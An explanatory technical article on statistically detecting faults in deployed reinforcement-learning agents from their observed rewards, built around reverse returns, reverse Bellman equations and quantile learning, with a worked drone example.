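# Detecting reward or policy changes in deployed reinforcement-learning agents from observed returns

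## The problem of monitoring a trained agent through its rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Engineers have used it to fly balloons in the stratosphere, control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors and match drivers with passengers. After deployment, a motor may wear out, a sensor may fail, or somebody may change how the system computes the reward, often without announcing it. The agent's rewards are still easy to monitor, because reading them requires no access to its inner workings. The problem is to decide from the rewards whether something has changed.

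### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five elements: the environment's possible states, the agent's available actions, the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent follows a policy, a possibly random rule for choosing an action in each state.

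A toy drone makes this concrete. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it move around a ring of four locations, L1 to L4, with a charging station at L4 that refills the battery to 100%. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and a counterclockwise move 1%. One move in a hundred fails, which leaves the drone where it was and costs nothing. The state is the location, the two actions are the two directions, and the reward is the battery used. ("Reward" is an odd word for a cost. The sign makes no difference to detecting a change, but in this example a bigger number is worse.)

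The forward return adds up the rewards still to come, each weighted by the discount:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Sₜ₊₁) Gₜ₊₁

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the step taken at time t, Sₜ₊₁ is the state that step leads to, and γ is the discount. With a constant discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much. Zhang and colleagues let the discount depend on the state. It is 1 at L1, L2 and L3 and 0 at L4, so the sum stops at the charger. If the drone goes from L1 to L2, back to L1 and then counterclockwise to L4, the rewards are 2, 1 and 1, and the return from the start is 4.

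The return varies from flight to flight. For a drone that picks its direction by tossing a fair coin, the average return from L1 is 4.5, because it needs three successful moves on average to reach the charger and each uses 1.5% of its battery on average. This average predicts how much battery the drone will use. Someone who comes across the drone mid-flight would rather know how much it should have used already. For this, they can use the reverse return, which accumulates past rewards instead of future ones.

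### From training to monitoring

In most projects, engineers train the agent, usually in simulation, and then freeze its policy. They run it for a while under conditions they trust and record what happens as reference data. Then they deploy the agent and compare its behavior with the reference data.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the practice of freezing an agent's policy after training "train-then-fix" and think it is a mistake. They argue that frozen systems such as the Go program AlphaGo and the agents that controlled balloons and fusion plasmas worked because their environments were stable, easy to simulate or encountered only briefly. Where a reward signal is still available after deployment, they want the agent to keep learning from it. That may well be right for a ride-sharing platform, but it is harder to accept for a car with a passenger in it, the example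 Greenberg and Mannor (2021) use in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* to explain why exploring new policies during deployment is sometimes unacceptable. An agent that keeps learning also still needs a monitor, and Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend online monitoring and a fallback policy. Monitoring such an agent is more complicated because its policy changes by design, so old recordings no longer represent its normal behaviour.

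The amount of reference data needed depends on the task. Greenberg and Mannor recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes per task (an episode is one run from start to reset), and found that 300 gave reasonable results on one of them. Ameur, Brik and Ksentini take their reference data from the last phase of training, after the policy has converged (*Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*). This avoids a separate recording phase, but an agent still in training may behave a little differently from the frozen one.

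A good score at the end of training does not remove the need for monitoring. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* warns that single scores and training curves can hide overfitting, and recommends tracking performance as a time series while the agent acts. Ameur and colleagues designed a system that, after an alarm, switches control to a simple rule-based policy and retrains the agent on recent data. Other operators might switch to manual control or stop the machine.

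### Reward, policy and environment changes

After a reward change, the same states and actions produce different rewards. Zhang and colleagues give their drone a faulty engine that burns an extra 2% of the battery on half of all steps.

A policy change is a shift in how the agent chooses its actions. For example, a drone that is supposed to go clockwise one time in ten goes clockwise nine times in ten after a navigation fault. Zhang and colleagues call this a "policy anomaly" and call a change in the rewards a "reward anomaly".

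An environment change alters which states follow from a given state and action. In the ordinary Pendulum task, an agent applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and keep it there. Behdin and colleagues built a variant, the Rusting Pendulum, in which friction at the hinge grows over a single run of 250,000 steps. They saved a copy of a learning agent's policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. On the ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, they fell behind because torques learned at low friction no longer lifted the rod, and 30 repeated runs followed the same trend. The rewards dropped because the rod spent more time in low-reward positions, although the reward formula never changed.

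One symptom can have several causes. The drone normally uses about 1.1% of its battery per step, but this rises to about 2.1% with the engine fault and about 1.9% with the navigation fault. Anyone watching average consumption would see that something was wrong but have little idea which fault it was.

Some changes are also hard to classify. Greenberg and Mannor tested their method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by altering gravity, the runner's mass and the "control cost", a penalty for using the motors. Raising the control cost is a reward change under the definitions above, because it lowers the reward for the same movement without changing the physics, but they describe all three as changes to the environment. Sensor faults, which *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) lists among the common disturbances after deployment, are even harder to classify.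 The agent's program is intact, but it acts on a false reading, so to an observer who can see the true state it looks like a policy change.

### False alarms, power and delay

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed. It reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, which might be the average reward over the last ten episodes. The monitor uses the reference data to estimate how much that number varies under the null hypothesis, and raises an alarm when the observed value is too far from what that variation would explain.

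The p-value measures how far out a result is on a common scale. It is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value does not show which assumption failed. If the engineers estimated the normal spread from too few runs, a healthy agent can repeatedly produce tiny p-values.

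People also often misread the p-value as the probability that nothing has changed. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training. A hypothetical example shows how much the error matters. If 10 of 1,000 drones are faulty, and a test flags 5% of the healthy ones and 80% of the faulty ones, it raises about 58 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

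The 80% in that example is the test's power, the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has happened. Power depends on that size, so a test can have high power against a doubled battery drain and almost none against a drain 5% above normal. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm in a stated period when nothing has changed. Greenberg and Mannor set it at 5% per 50 episodes for HalfCheetah. Work on change detection often uses the same term for one divided by the average time to a false alarm, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) do in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

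Detection delay is the time between the change and the first alarm after it. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream of random numbers with standard deviation 1 whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500, a shift too small to see by eye. They apply CUSUM, a standard procedure that accumulates evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 samples after the change. A threshold of 1 would make the procedure react faster, but it gives a false alarm at sample 112, well before the change. This is one simulated run, so the exact numbers mean little, but any choice of threshold involves a trade-off between delay and false alarms. Whether 60 samples is a long delay depends on the application. It is two months for daily readings and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second.

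### One look or a continuous stream

Zhang and colleagues consider an owner who leaves the drone running for several weeks and returns to find it at L1. The owner could answer most questions from a full log of the flight, but the log grows with the length of the trip and a very small device can't store it. The drone can instead keep a single running total of the battery used since the last charge, overwriting it at every step. The owner must then decide whether this number is consistent with the drone's location. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may be less accurate than examining a full log, but propose it for hardware with little memory, such as satellites and other embedded systems. The delay in detecting a change depends mostly on how often somebody checks.

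Greenberg and Mannor's monitor receives every reward in a continuous stream and can run up to 40 tests per episode in HalfCheetah. They want it to detect changes within tens of episodes, and critical failures within less than one. Evidence accumulates in a stream, so a drop too small to detect in one reward becomes clear over many episodes. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

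### What every method takes for granted

All of these methods need rewards that remain observable after deployment. Deployed systems can often record them. A recommendation system can log clicks, a ride-sharing platform can count completed rides, and a coding assistant can track which suggestions its users accept. But many agents are trained in laboratories with instruments that measure their rewards, then deployed where those instruments are absent. Behdin and colleagues mention the robot vacuum cleaner, which engineers can score thoroughly in the factory but hardly at all in a home. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the methods have no observed rewards to monitor.

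Observed rewards may also stay normal when something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed HalfCheetah agents in 168 trials and compared two monitors, each of which raised an alarm when a quantity strayed more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. The monitor based on rewards detected 44% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 184 observation windows. The other, which measured how well observations, actions and outcomes predicted one another, detected 89%, with a median delay of 42. The comparison slightly favoured the second monitor, because it tracked four quantities and raised an alarm if any one of them strayed, which also gives it more chances of a false alarm. A more refined reward test might also have done better. Still, an agent that partly compensates for a noisy sensor can keep its rewards close to normal, and no analysis of rewards alone can detect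 a fault that leaves them unchanged.

Monitoring also requires reference data that represent the agent's normal behaviour. If the fault was already present during the recording, the monitor will treat it as normal. If the recording covers only some of the conditions the agent will meet, the others will set off false alarms.

### Why the raw rewards are hard to test

A monitor that compares recent rewards with recorded ones and raises an alarm when they are lower must account for the agent's state, because the normal reward depends on it. In Pendulum, the reward is minus the squared angle from upright, with small penalties for speed and torque. A rod hanging straight down therefore earns about −9.9 per step, and a rod balanced upright earns about 0. A reward of −9.9 is normal at the start of a run but alarming once the rod should be upright.

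Monitoring must also account for the time step within the episode, because the variance of the rewards can change from step to step. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 HalfCheetah episodes of 1,000 steps each and found that the variance kept changing throughout the episode. In Pendulum, the variance at one time step can be up to 100,000 times that at another. So a single threshold for all steps would be far too loose for the low-variance steps or far too tight for the high-variance ones.

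Rewards at neighbouring steps are correlated. In HalfCheetah the correlation extends over hundreds of steps, because a runner that stumbles keeps earning less for a while. Textbook tests such as basic CUSUM assume independent samples, and ignoring even weak correlation causes large errors. If each pair among 100 normally distributed rewards has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is about 11 times what the formula for independent samples gives, and a threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms produces about 31%.

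A common workaround is to treat each whole episode as one sample, since separate episodes can reasonably be considered independent. The monitor must then wait for the episode to end, and it loses any information in the pattern of rewards within the episode. A device that stores only one number has no such pattern to examine anyway. The useful comparison for the drone's owner is between the battery used so far and the normal amount for a drone at L1.

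## The reward accumulated on the way to a state

The battery used so far is a running total. The normal amount is harder to get because it is an average over every route a healthy drone could have taken to L1, including detours and failed moves. Zhang and colleagues showed how to calculate this average, and how to learn it from the drone's own flights when the transition probabilities are unknown.

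### The reverse return

The running total is the reverse return, written Ḡ:

Ḡₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) Ḡₜ₋₁, starting from Ḡ₀ = 0

At each step the drone multiplies the old total by the discount at the state it has just left, then adds the newest reward. In the forward return the discount weakens later rewards; here it weakens earlier ones. Because the discount is 0 only at the charger, the total carries over in full until the drone leaves L4, and that step wipes out everything before it. A short flight that starts at L4 shows the reset:

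| Step | Move | Reward | Discount at the location just left | Reverse return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L4 to L3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | L3 to L4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | L4 to L1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | L1 to L2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | L2, move fails | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | L2 to L1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

After step 2 the drone is back at the charger, but the total is still 3, the battery used on the trip it has just finished. The total resets one step later, while the drone continues without stopping or restarting. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) call this "soft termination" in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*.

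Each update needs only the old total, the latest reward and one discount. A battery gauge would give the same information in this example, but the recursion also works for rewards that no gauge measures. It also allows discounts between 0 and 1, which reduce the weight of old rewards gradually instead of removing them all at a charger.

### The reverse Bellman equation

The normal amount depends on how long the drone has been flying. A drone that starts at L4 and is at L1 one step later has used exactly 2% of its battery. If it is at L1 after a hundred steps, it could have taken many routes. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a limit, defining v̄(s) as the average reverse return at state s once the drone has flown for so long that its starting point no longer matters. They call v̄ a "reverse general value function", shortened here to "reverse value".

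To find v̄(s), replace Ḡₜ by its definition. The reverse value is then the average of Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) Ḡₜ₋₁ over all the ways the drone could have arrived at s. This requires the probability that a drone now at s was previously at s′ and took action a. The policy and the physics only give probabilities in the other direction, from the present state to the next one. Bayes' rule turns them around:

b(s′, a | s) = d(s′) π(a | s′) p(s | s′, a) / d(s)

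Here π(a | s′) is the probability that the policy chooses a at s′, p(s | s′, a) is the probability that this action leads to s, and d is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the drone spends in each state. The numerator is how often the drone takes action a at s′ and lands in s, and the denominator is how often it is at s, however it got there. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) derive the same formula in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*.

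One more step finishes the derivation. Once we know that the drone was at s′, the route it took to get there has no bearing on where it went next. The average of the old total is therefore just v̄(s′), which gives the reverse Bellman equation:

v̄(s) = Σ b(s′, a | s) [ r(s′, a, s) + γ(s′) v̄(s′) ]

The sum runs over all previous states and actions, and r(s′, a, s) is the average reward for that move. (Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state and action. They note that it extends directly to cases like this one, where a failed move costs nothing.)

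Dividing by d(s) makes the backward probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an average. *Reinforcement Ranking* (2013) uses a different "reverse Bellman equation" to score web pages by the pages that link to them. That equation leaves out this normalisation, so its scores are generally not averages.

The forward Bellman equation has no term like the stationary distribution, because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The stationary distribution makes reverse values more sensitive to the policy, which determines where the drone tends to come from as well as what it does next. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Off-Policy Evaluation Approach for General Value Function* that the reverse equation is valid only for data that follow the policy's own stationary distribution. This makes it harder to learn from flights under another policy.

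The theory requires two conditions. The first is that the chain of states is ergodic, which Satija and colleagues define as irreducible (the agent can get from any state to any other) and aperiodic (its visits do not follow a fixed cycle). The drone's chain is aperiodic only because its moves sometimes fail. If they never failed, a drone that started at L4 would be at L2 or L4 after every even number of steps. The second condition is that a certain matrix has an inverse. In an ergodic chain, this rules out a discount of 1 in every state, which would let the total grow without limit.

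Zhang and colleagues say that real problems with a recurring structure easily satisfy these conditions. That seems right for a drone that keeps returning to its charger, but a probe that makes one outward journey has no long-run average to compare with.

### The drone's normal values

The ring is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability that the policy chooses clockwise (L1, L2, L3, L4 and back to L1). The average cost of a successful move is then c = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. By symmetry, the drone spends a quarter of its time at each location whatever p is, so the stationary distribution cancels out of the backward probabilities.

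Leaving aside failed moves, a drone at L1 came either from L4 by a clockwise move, with probability p, or from L2 by a counterclockwise move, with probability 1 − p. If it came from L4, it has used 2. If it came from L2, it has used 1 plus whatever it had used at L2. Failed moves change neither the location nor the total, so they drop out of the equation. The same reasoning at L2 and L3 gives:

v̄(L1) = c + (1 − p) v̄(L2)

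v̄(L2) = c + p v̄(L1) + (1 − p) v̄(L3)

v̄(L3) = c + p v̄(L2)

Substituting the outer two equations into the middle one gives v̄(L2) = 2c + 2p(1 − p) v̄(L2), and so

v̄(L2) = 2c / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

A healthy drone goes clockwise one time in ten, so p = 0.1 and c = 1.1. Then v̄(L2) = 2.2/0.82, or about 2.68. The navigation fault raises p to 0.9. The engine fault does not change p but adds an average of 1 to the cost of every step, including failed steps.

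| Location | Healthy drone | Navigation fault | Engine fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.51 | 2.36 | 6.74 |
| L2 | 2.68 | 4.63 | 5.15 |
| L3 | 1.37 | 6.07 | 2.62 |

A healthy drone usually leaves the charger counterclockwise, so it has typically gone most of the way around the ring when it reaches L1. With the navigation fault, most drones at L1 have only just left the charger. This lowers the average at L1, even though the fault raises consumption per step, so an owner checking only for high readings would miss the fault there. At L3, the same fault more than quadruples the average. The engine fault multiplies all three values by the same factor, about 1.9, because it doesn't change the drone's routes.

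We can use the value at L4 to check the arithmetic. The drone spends a quarter of its time there, so its visits are four steps apart on average, and each step adds 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 to the total. The average total on arrival should therefore be four times that, about 4.36, and the reverse Bellman equation gives the same answer.

Larger problems need a computer, which can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly. For the healthy drone, again leaving out failed moves, a guess of zero everywhere becomes 2.09, 2.20 and 1.21 at L1, L2 and L3 after two rounds. After six rounds it is 3.47, 2.67 and 1.36, within 0.05 of the solution. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their two conditions, the right-hand side of the equation is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different guesses brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. The equation therefore has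 exactly one solution, and repeated application always converges to it.

Their proof measures closeness by the largest difference over all states, after giving each state its own weight. The drone example shows why the weights are needed. The error at L2 after one round is 0.1 times the old error at L1 plus 0.9 times the old error at L3. If both old errors were the same size, the new error at L2 would be just as large, and an unweighted maximum might not shrink in that round. The errors at L1 and L3 do shrink, because those states border the charger, where the total resets. The error at L2 then shrinks one round later.

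### Why a forward value function does not answer the question

An ordinary value function gives the average forward return from each state. For the healthy drone, these averages are 1.37 at L1, 2.68 at L2 and 3.51 at L3, which are the reverse values in the opposite order. A drone at L1 has already used a lot of energy but needs little more, because its next move will probably take it to the charger.

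Starting an episode at L4 and ending it when the drone arrives at L1 doesn't make the forward value of L4 equal to the battery used so far. Zhang and colleagues give the flight L4, L3, L4, L1 as a counterexample, which makes up the first three steps of the table of reverse returns above. The forward sum is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but the drone has used only 2 since its last charge. To correct the sum, the reward for moving from L3 to L4 would have to cancel all the rewards before it. It would have to be −1 on this flight, but −4 if the drone had made a detour from L3 to L2 and back. Rewards in a Markov decision process can't depend on history in this way.

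The trick still gives the right *average* for this drone, 3.51, because the symmetry of the ring makes two errors cancel. It wrongly includes battery used before a recharge, but it also stops at the first arrival at L1, so it leaves out cases where the drone has passed through L1 several times since charging.

They do not cancel in general. Zhang and colleagues also raise the case where L2 is a charging station too. A drone at L1 would then always have come straight from a charger, and the normal amount would be 1.1. The forward trick gives 3.51 for drones that start at L4 and 1.37 for drones that start at L2. Combining the two values requires the stationary distribution, which the operator usually doesn't know. Even the correct equal weights give 2.44, more than twice the true 1.1.

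Adding the battery level to the state solves the reward problem but considerably increases the number of states. It also makes the transition probabilities depend on the reward, since each move changes the battery level by the energy it uses. Data gathered with one reward function would no longer be usable for learning about another.

### Learning the values from experience

The calculations so far used the policy and the transition probabilities. Without them, the drone can learn its reverse values by Reverse TD. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a family of methods that improve one estimate by comparing it with the estimate one step away. Suppose the drone keeps a table V with one estimate per location. At each step:

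1. It moves from Sₜ₋₁ to Sₜ and records the reward Rₜ.
2. It computes a target, Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) V(Sₜ₋₁).
3. It subtracts the present estimate from the target to get the error, δ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) V(Sₜ₋₁) − V(Sₜ).
4. It adds αδ to V(Sₜ), where α is a small step size.

For example, suppose the table holds 3.0 for L1 and 2.5 for L2, and the step size is 0.1. The drone flies counterclockwise from L2 to L1, at a cost of 1. The target is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and the error is 0.5, so the estimate for L1 rises to 3.05. If the drone had come from L4 instead, the target would have been 2 regardless of the table's value for L4, and the estimate would have fallen to 2.9.

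Reverse TD uses the same records as ordinary TD learning, but it corrects the estimate for the state the agent has just reached rather than the one it has just left. The drone never has to fly backwards, or simulate doing so, because in ordinary flight it already arrives at L1 from L2 and L4 in the proportions given by the backward probabilities. Satija and colleagues prove, for their own version, that samples from the forward chain are enough to estimate averages over the backward chain.

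A table is impractical when there are very many states, so Zhang and colleagues let V(s) be a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. The last line of the update then adds αδ times the features of Sₜ to the weights. They proved that, under the two conditions above, the weights converge with probability 1 if no feature is a combination of the others and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). V then converges to the exact reverse values if every state has its own feature, and generally to an approximation if there are fewer features.

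### How much to rely on earlier estimates

The target in Reverse TD contains V(Sₜ₋₁), which is itself only an estimate. The drone also has the actual total from the previous step, Ḡₜ₋₁, and could use that instead. Reverse TD(λ) mixes the two, with λ between 0 and 1:

target = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) [ (1 − λ) V(Sₜ₋₁) + λ Ḡₜ₋₁ ]

Setting λ = 0 gives the method just described. When λ = 1, the target no longer includes the estimate and becomes Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) Ḡₜ₋₁, which is the definition of Ḡₜ. The method is then plain regression from the drone's location to the total it has just observed, and it fits the average total for each location.

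The reverse return is much more convenient to estimate by regression than the forward return because it is available at every step, whereas the forward return is unknown until the episode ends. Gupta, Jordan and colleagues (2023) make the same observation in *From Past to Future*, noting that the regression can run online with only one stored number.

A smaller λ can help because observed totals are noisy. For the drone that tosses a fair coin to pick its direction, the total at L2 averages 6, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 across visits. Once the estimates are accurate, the target for λ = 0 at L2 is 6.5 if the drone came from L1 and 5.5 if it came from L3, a standard deviation of only 0.5. At L1 the standard deviation falls less, from about 4.0 to 2.5, because arrivals from the charger and from L2 imply very different totals. But a small λ biases the target early on, when the estimates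 behind it are still wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared λ = 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 on this coin-tossing drone. They calculated the true reverse values analytically and measured the squared distance between these and the learned table during training. For each λ they tried four constant step sizes between 0.001 and 0.05 and averaged over 30 runs. They chose the step size once for the fastest learning and once for the smallest final error. Smaller values of λ did best. Bias fell quickly at the start of training, and after that the main obstacle was noise in the targets.

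This result comes from one very small problem with constant step sizes, which keep the estimates from settling. Regression would also reach the right averages given enough data and shrinking steps, and it has an advantage if the recorded state leaves out something relevant. For example, if wind affected both the drone's direction and its consumption, but the table had entries only for locations, earlier estimates could pass on a systematic error, while regression would still find the correct average total at each location. But for the drone as defined, the location contains everything relevant, so there is little reason to choose λ = 1.

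### Earlier uses of backward learning

Before 2020, researchers had passed estimates from earlier states to later ones mostly to improve other learning algorithms. *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans, 2007) uses explicit stationary distributions instead of value functions, which can diverge during learning. *Derivatives of Logarithmic Stationary Distributions for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Uchibe and colleagues, 2010) applies TD learning to a backward chain to estimate how small changes in the policy affect the stationary distribution.

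*Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation* (2017) introduced COP-TD, which learns how much more often one policy visits each state than another does. Gelada and Bellemare (2019) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* that its update runs "in reverse" compared with ordinary TD, and they add a discount to make it more stable. These updates contain no rewards, so they can't be used to estimate how much battery a drone should have used.

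The direct inspiration for the reverse return was the "followon trace" of Sutton and colleagues, a running total that sets how strongly their algorithm learns from each step:

Fₜ = γ ρₜ₋₁ Fₜ₋₁ + 1

The factor ρ corrects for a difference between the policy that gathers the data and the policy under study, and equals 1 when they are the same. Replacing the constant 1 in the recursion with the latest reward gives the reverse return. Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to use this kind of recursion to detect anomalies.

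In work on safety the same year, Satija and colleagues used reverse values to keep an agent's total cost per episode below a limit. At each state, they add the average cost so far to the expected cost still to come and restrict the policy accordingly. For this purpose, the average can replace the actual total so far. Monitoring requires both the average and the actual total, as well as an estimate of how far apart they can be when the agent is healthy, which depends on the whole distribution of the reverse return at each state.

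## Learning the distribution of returns for each state

A healthy drone at L1 has used 3.51% of its battery on average, so a reading of 4% is slightly closer to the average than a reading of 3%. But at L1, a healthy drone has used 3% nearly three-quarters of the time and can never have used 4%. To reach L1 from the charger, it must make either one more clockwise move than counterclockwise moves, which uses 2%, 5%, 8% and so on, or three more counterclockwise moves than clockwise moves, which uses 3%, 6%, 9% and so on. A drone with the engine fault can use 4% in a single move.

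The standard deviation doesn't help, because at L1 it is about 1.6, which makes a reading of 4 look ordinary. The average and standard deviation are enough to judge how surprising a reading is only if the shape of the distribution is known, and the distribution here is far from a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the whole distribution of the reverse return at each state and later use it to score how unusual a reading is.

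### The drone's exact distributions

We can work out the healthy distributions by tracing the drone's route backwards, again leaving out failed moves. Two moves before reaching L2, the drone was either at the charger (L4) or at L2. It came by L4, L3, L2 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a total of 2, or by L4, L1, L2 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 4. The remaining probability, 0.18, is that it started at L2 and made a detour to a neighbouring location and back, which adds 3 to the total whichever neighbour it visited. A total of 5 therefore has probability 0.18 × 0.81, or about 0.146, and each further detour multiplies the probability by 0.18 again.

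The distributions for the other two locations follow from L2's in one step. A drone at L3 came straight from the charger with probability 0.9, in which case it has used 1. Otherwise it has used 2 more than it had at L2, so its total is 4 with probability 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. A drone at L1 has used 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise 1 more than it had at L2.

| Battery used (%) | Probability at L1 | Probability at L2 | Probability at L3 |
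|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.146 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.131 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 9 or more | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

### The distributional reverse Bellman operator

The general rule is the reverse Bellman equation with distributions in place of averages. To update the distribution at a state, choose a previous state and action with the backward probabilities b, take the distribution at that previous state, multiply all its values by the discount there, and add the reward for the move. Then mix the results for all the possible previous states and actions. In symbols:

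(Tη)(s) = Σ b(s′, a | s) · Law[ r + γ(s′) X(s′) ]

Here η is the current collection of distributions, one per state. X(s′) is a random draw from the distribution at s′, and "Law" means "the distribution of". If the reward r is random, the mixture also runs over its possible values. For a drone that has just left the charger, multiplying by the discount of 0 turns the old distribution into a single point at 0, and adding the reward moves that point to 1 or 2.

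Zhang and colleagues prove that T is a contraction, just like the update for averages, and so has exactly one fixed point. They measure closeness with the Cramér distance. This compares two distributions through their cumulative functions F₁ and F₂, which give the probability of a value at or below x:

ℓ₂ = ( ∫ (F₁(x) − F₂(x))² dx )^½

Adding a reward shifts both curves sideways by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. Multiplying the values by γ squeezes the curves horizontally but not vertically, so the *squared* distance shrinks by a factor of γ. For example, two distributions concentrated at 0 and at 1 are a distance of 1 apart. With γ = 0.25, the points move to 0 and 0.25, and the distance falls to 0.5. Mixing distributions keeps the squared distance at or below the average of the squared distances between their parts. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018)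 used these properties in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* to show that the forward operator shrinks distances by at least a factor of √γ.

In the reverse case, the new squared distance at a state is at most the average, over previous states, of γ(s′) times the old squared distance there. The error bound for the averages has the same form, so a suitable weight for each state again makes the largest error shrink. The printed proof omits the stationary distribution from the backward probabilities at this step, but restoring it does not affect the result because the two matrices have the same eigenvalues. For the drone, without failed moves, two rounds cut the squared error at L2 to at most its old value times the probability of the detour, 0.18.

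### Learning quantiles one step at a time

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution for every state, so it needs an approximation. Rowland and colleagues analyse one that fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. This would suit the drone well, since its totals are whole numbers, but it requires knowing the range of returns in advance.

Zhang and colleagues fix the probabilities and learn the values instead. They keep 20 quantiles per state, at levels 2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%. The 97.5% quantile is the value below which 97.5% of the distribution lies. Each of the 20 values stands for one twentieth of the probability.

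After a move from Sₜ₋₁ to Sₜ, every quantile q_j at the previous state supplies a target, Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) q_j(Sₜ₋₁). The algorithm compares all 20 targets with all 20 estimates at Sₜ. For an estimate at level τ, the quantile regression loss is τ times the distance to a target above it and 1 − τ times the distance to a target below it. At the 90% level, a target above the estimate therefore pulls nine times as hard as one below. The pulls balance when nine times as many targets lie below as above, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. With a step size α, the update is:

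q_i ← q_i + α (τ_i − share of targets below q_i)

A small example uses four quantiles instead of 20. Suppose the estimates at L2 are already correct, at 2, 2, 2 and 5, and the drone flies from L2 to L1 at a cost of 1. The targets are 3, 3, 3 and 6. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates at L1 change as follows:

| Level | Old estimate | Share of targets below | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
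| 12.5% | 2.5 | 0 | +0.0125 | 2.5125 |
| 37.5% | 3.2 | 0.75 | −0.0375 | 3.1625 |
| 62.5% | 3.4 | 0.75 | −0.0125 | 3.3875 |
| 87.5% | 5.0 | 0.75 | +0.0125 | 5.0125 |

All four estimates move towards the exact quantiles, which are 3, 3, 3 and 6. If the drone had come from the charger, every target would have been 2 and the lowest estimate would have fallen by 0.0875, seven times the 0.0125 it rose here. But only one arrival in ten comes from the charger, so over ten typical arrivals the lowest estimate rises by 9 × 0.0125 and falls by 0.0875, a net rise of 0.025.

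In this update, a target just below an estimate counts as much as one far below it, so the estimates keep jittering once they are nearly right. Zhang and colleagues smooth the loss with the Huber function, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ and linear beyond it, so that small errors cause small corrections. As a side effect, the estimates can settle close to the true quantiles without reaching them. With κ = 1, the move from L2 would have left the second estimate at 3.2, where the downward pull of the three targets at 3 (3 × 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.375) equals the upward pull of the target at 6 (0.375 × 1 = 0.375).

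For the drone, the estimates fit in a table. Reacher is a simulated two-jointed robot arm that moves its tip to a goal position. For this task, Zhang and colleagues use a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 20 outputs, one per quantile. They train it on batches of 128 moves drawn from the 10,000 most recent. Adjusting the network for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the targets would shift with every update if the same network computed them. The algorithm instead computes them with a second copy, the target network, which it refreshes only every 100 steps.

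### Whether the estimates converge, and to what

A contracting operator doesn't guarantee that an algorithm learning from single moves will converge. For forward returns, Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that with tables and the unsmoothed loss, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the fixed points of a simpler procedure. That procedure repeatedly applies the exact operator and keeps only the chosen quantiles. The rewards don't need a finite variance, because each update has a bounded size however extreme the reward.

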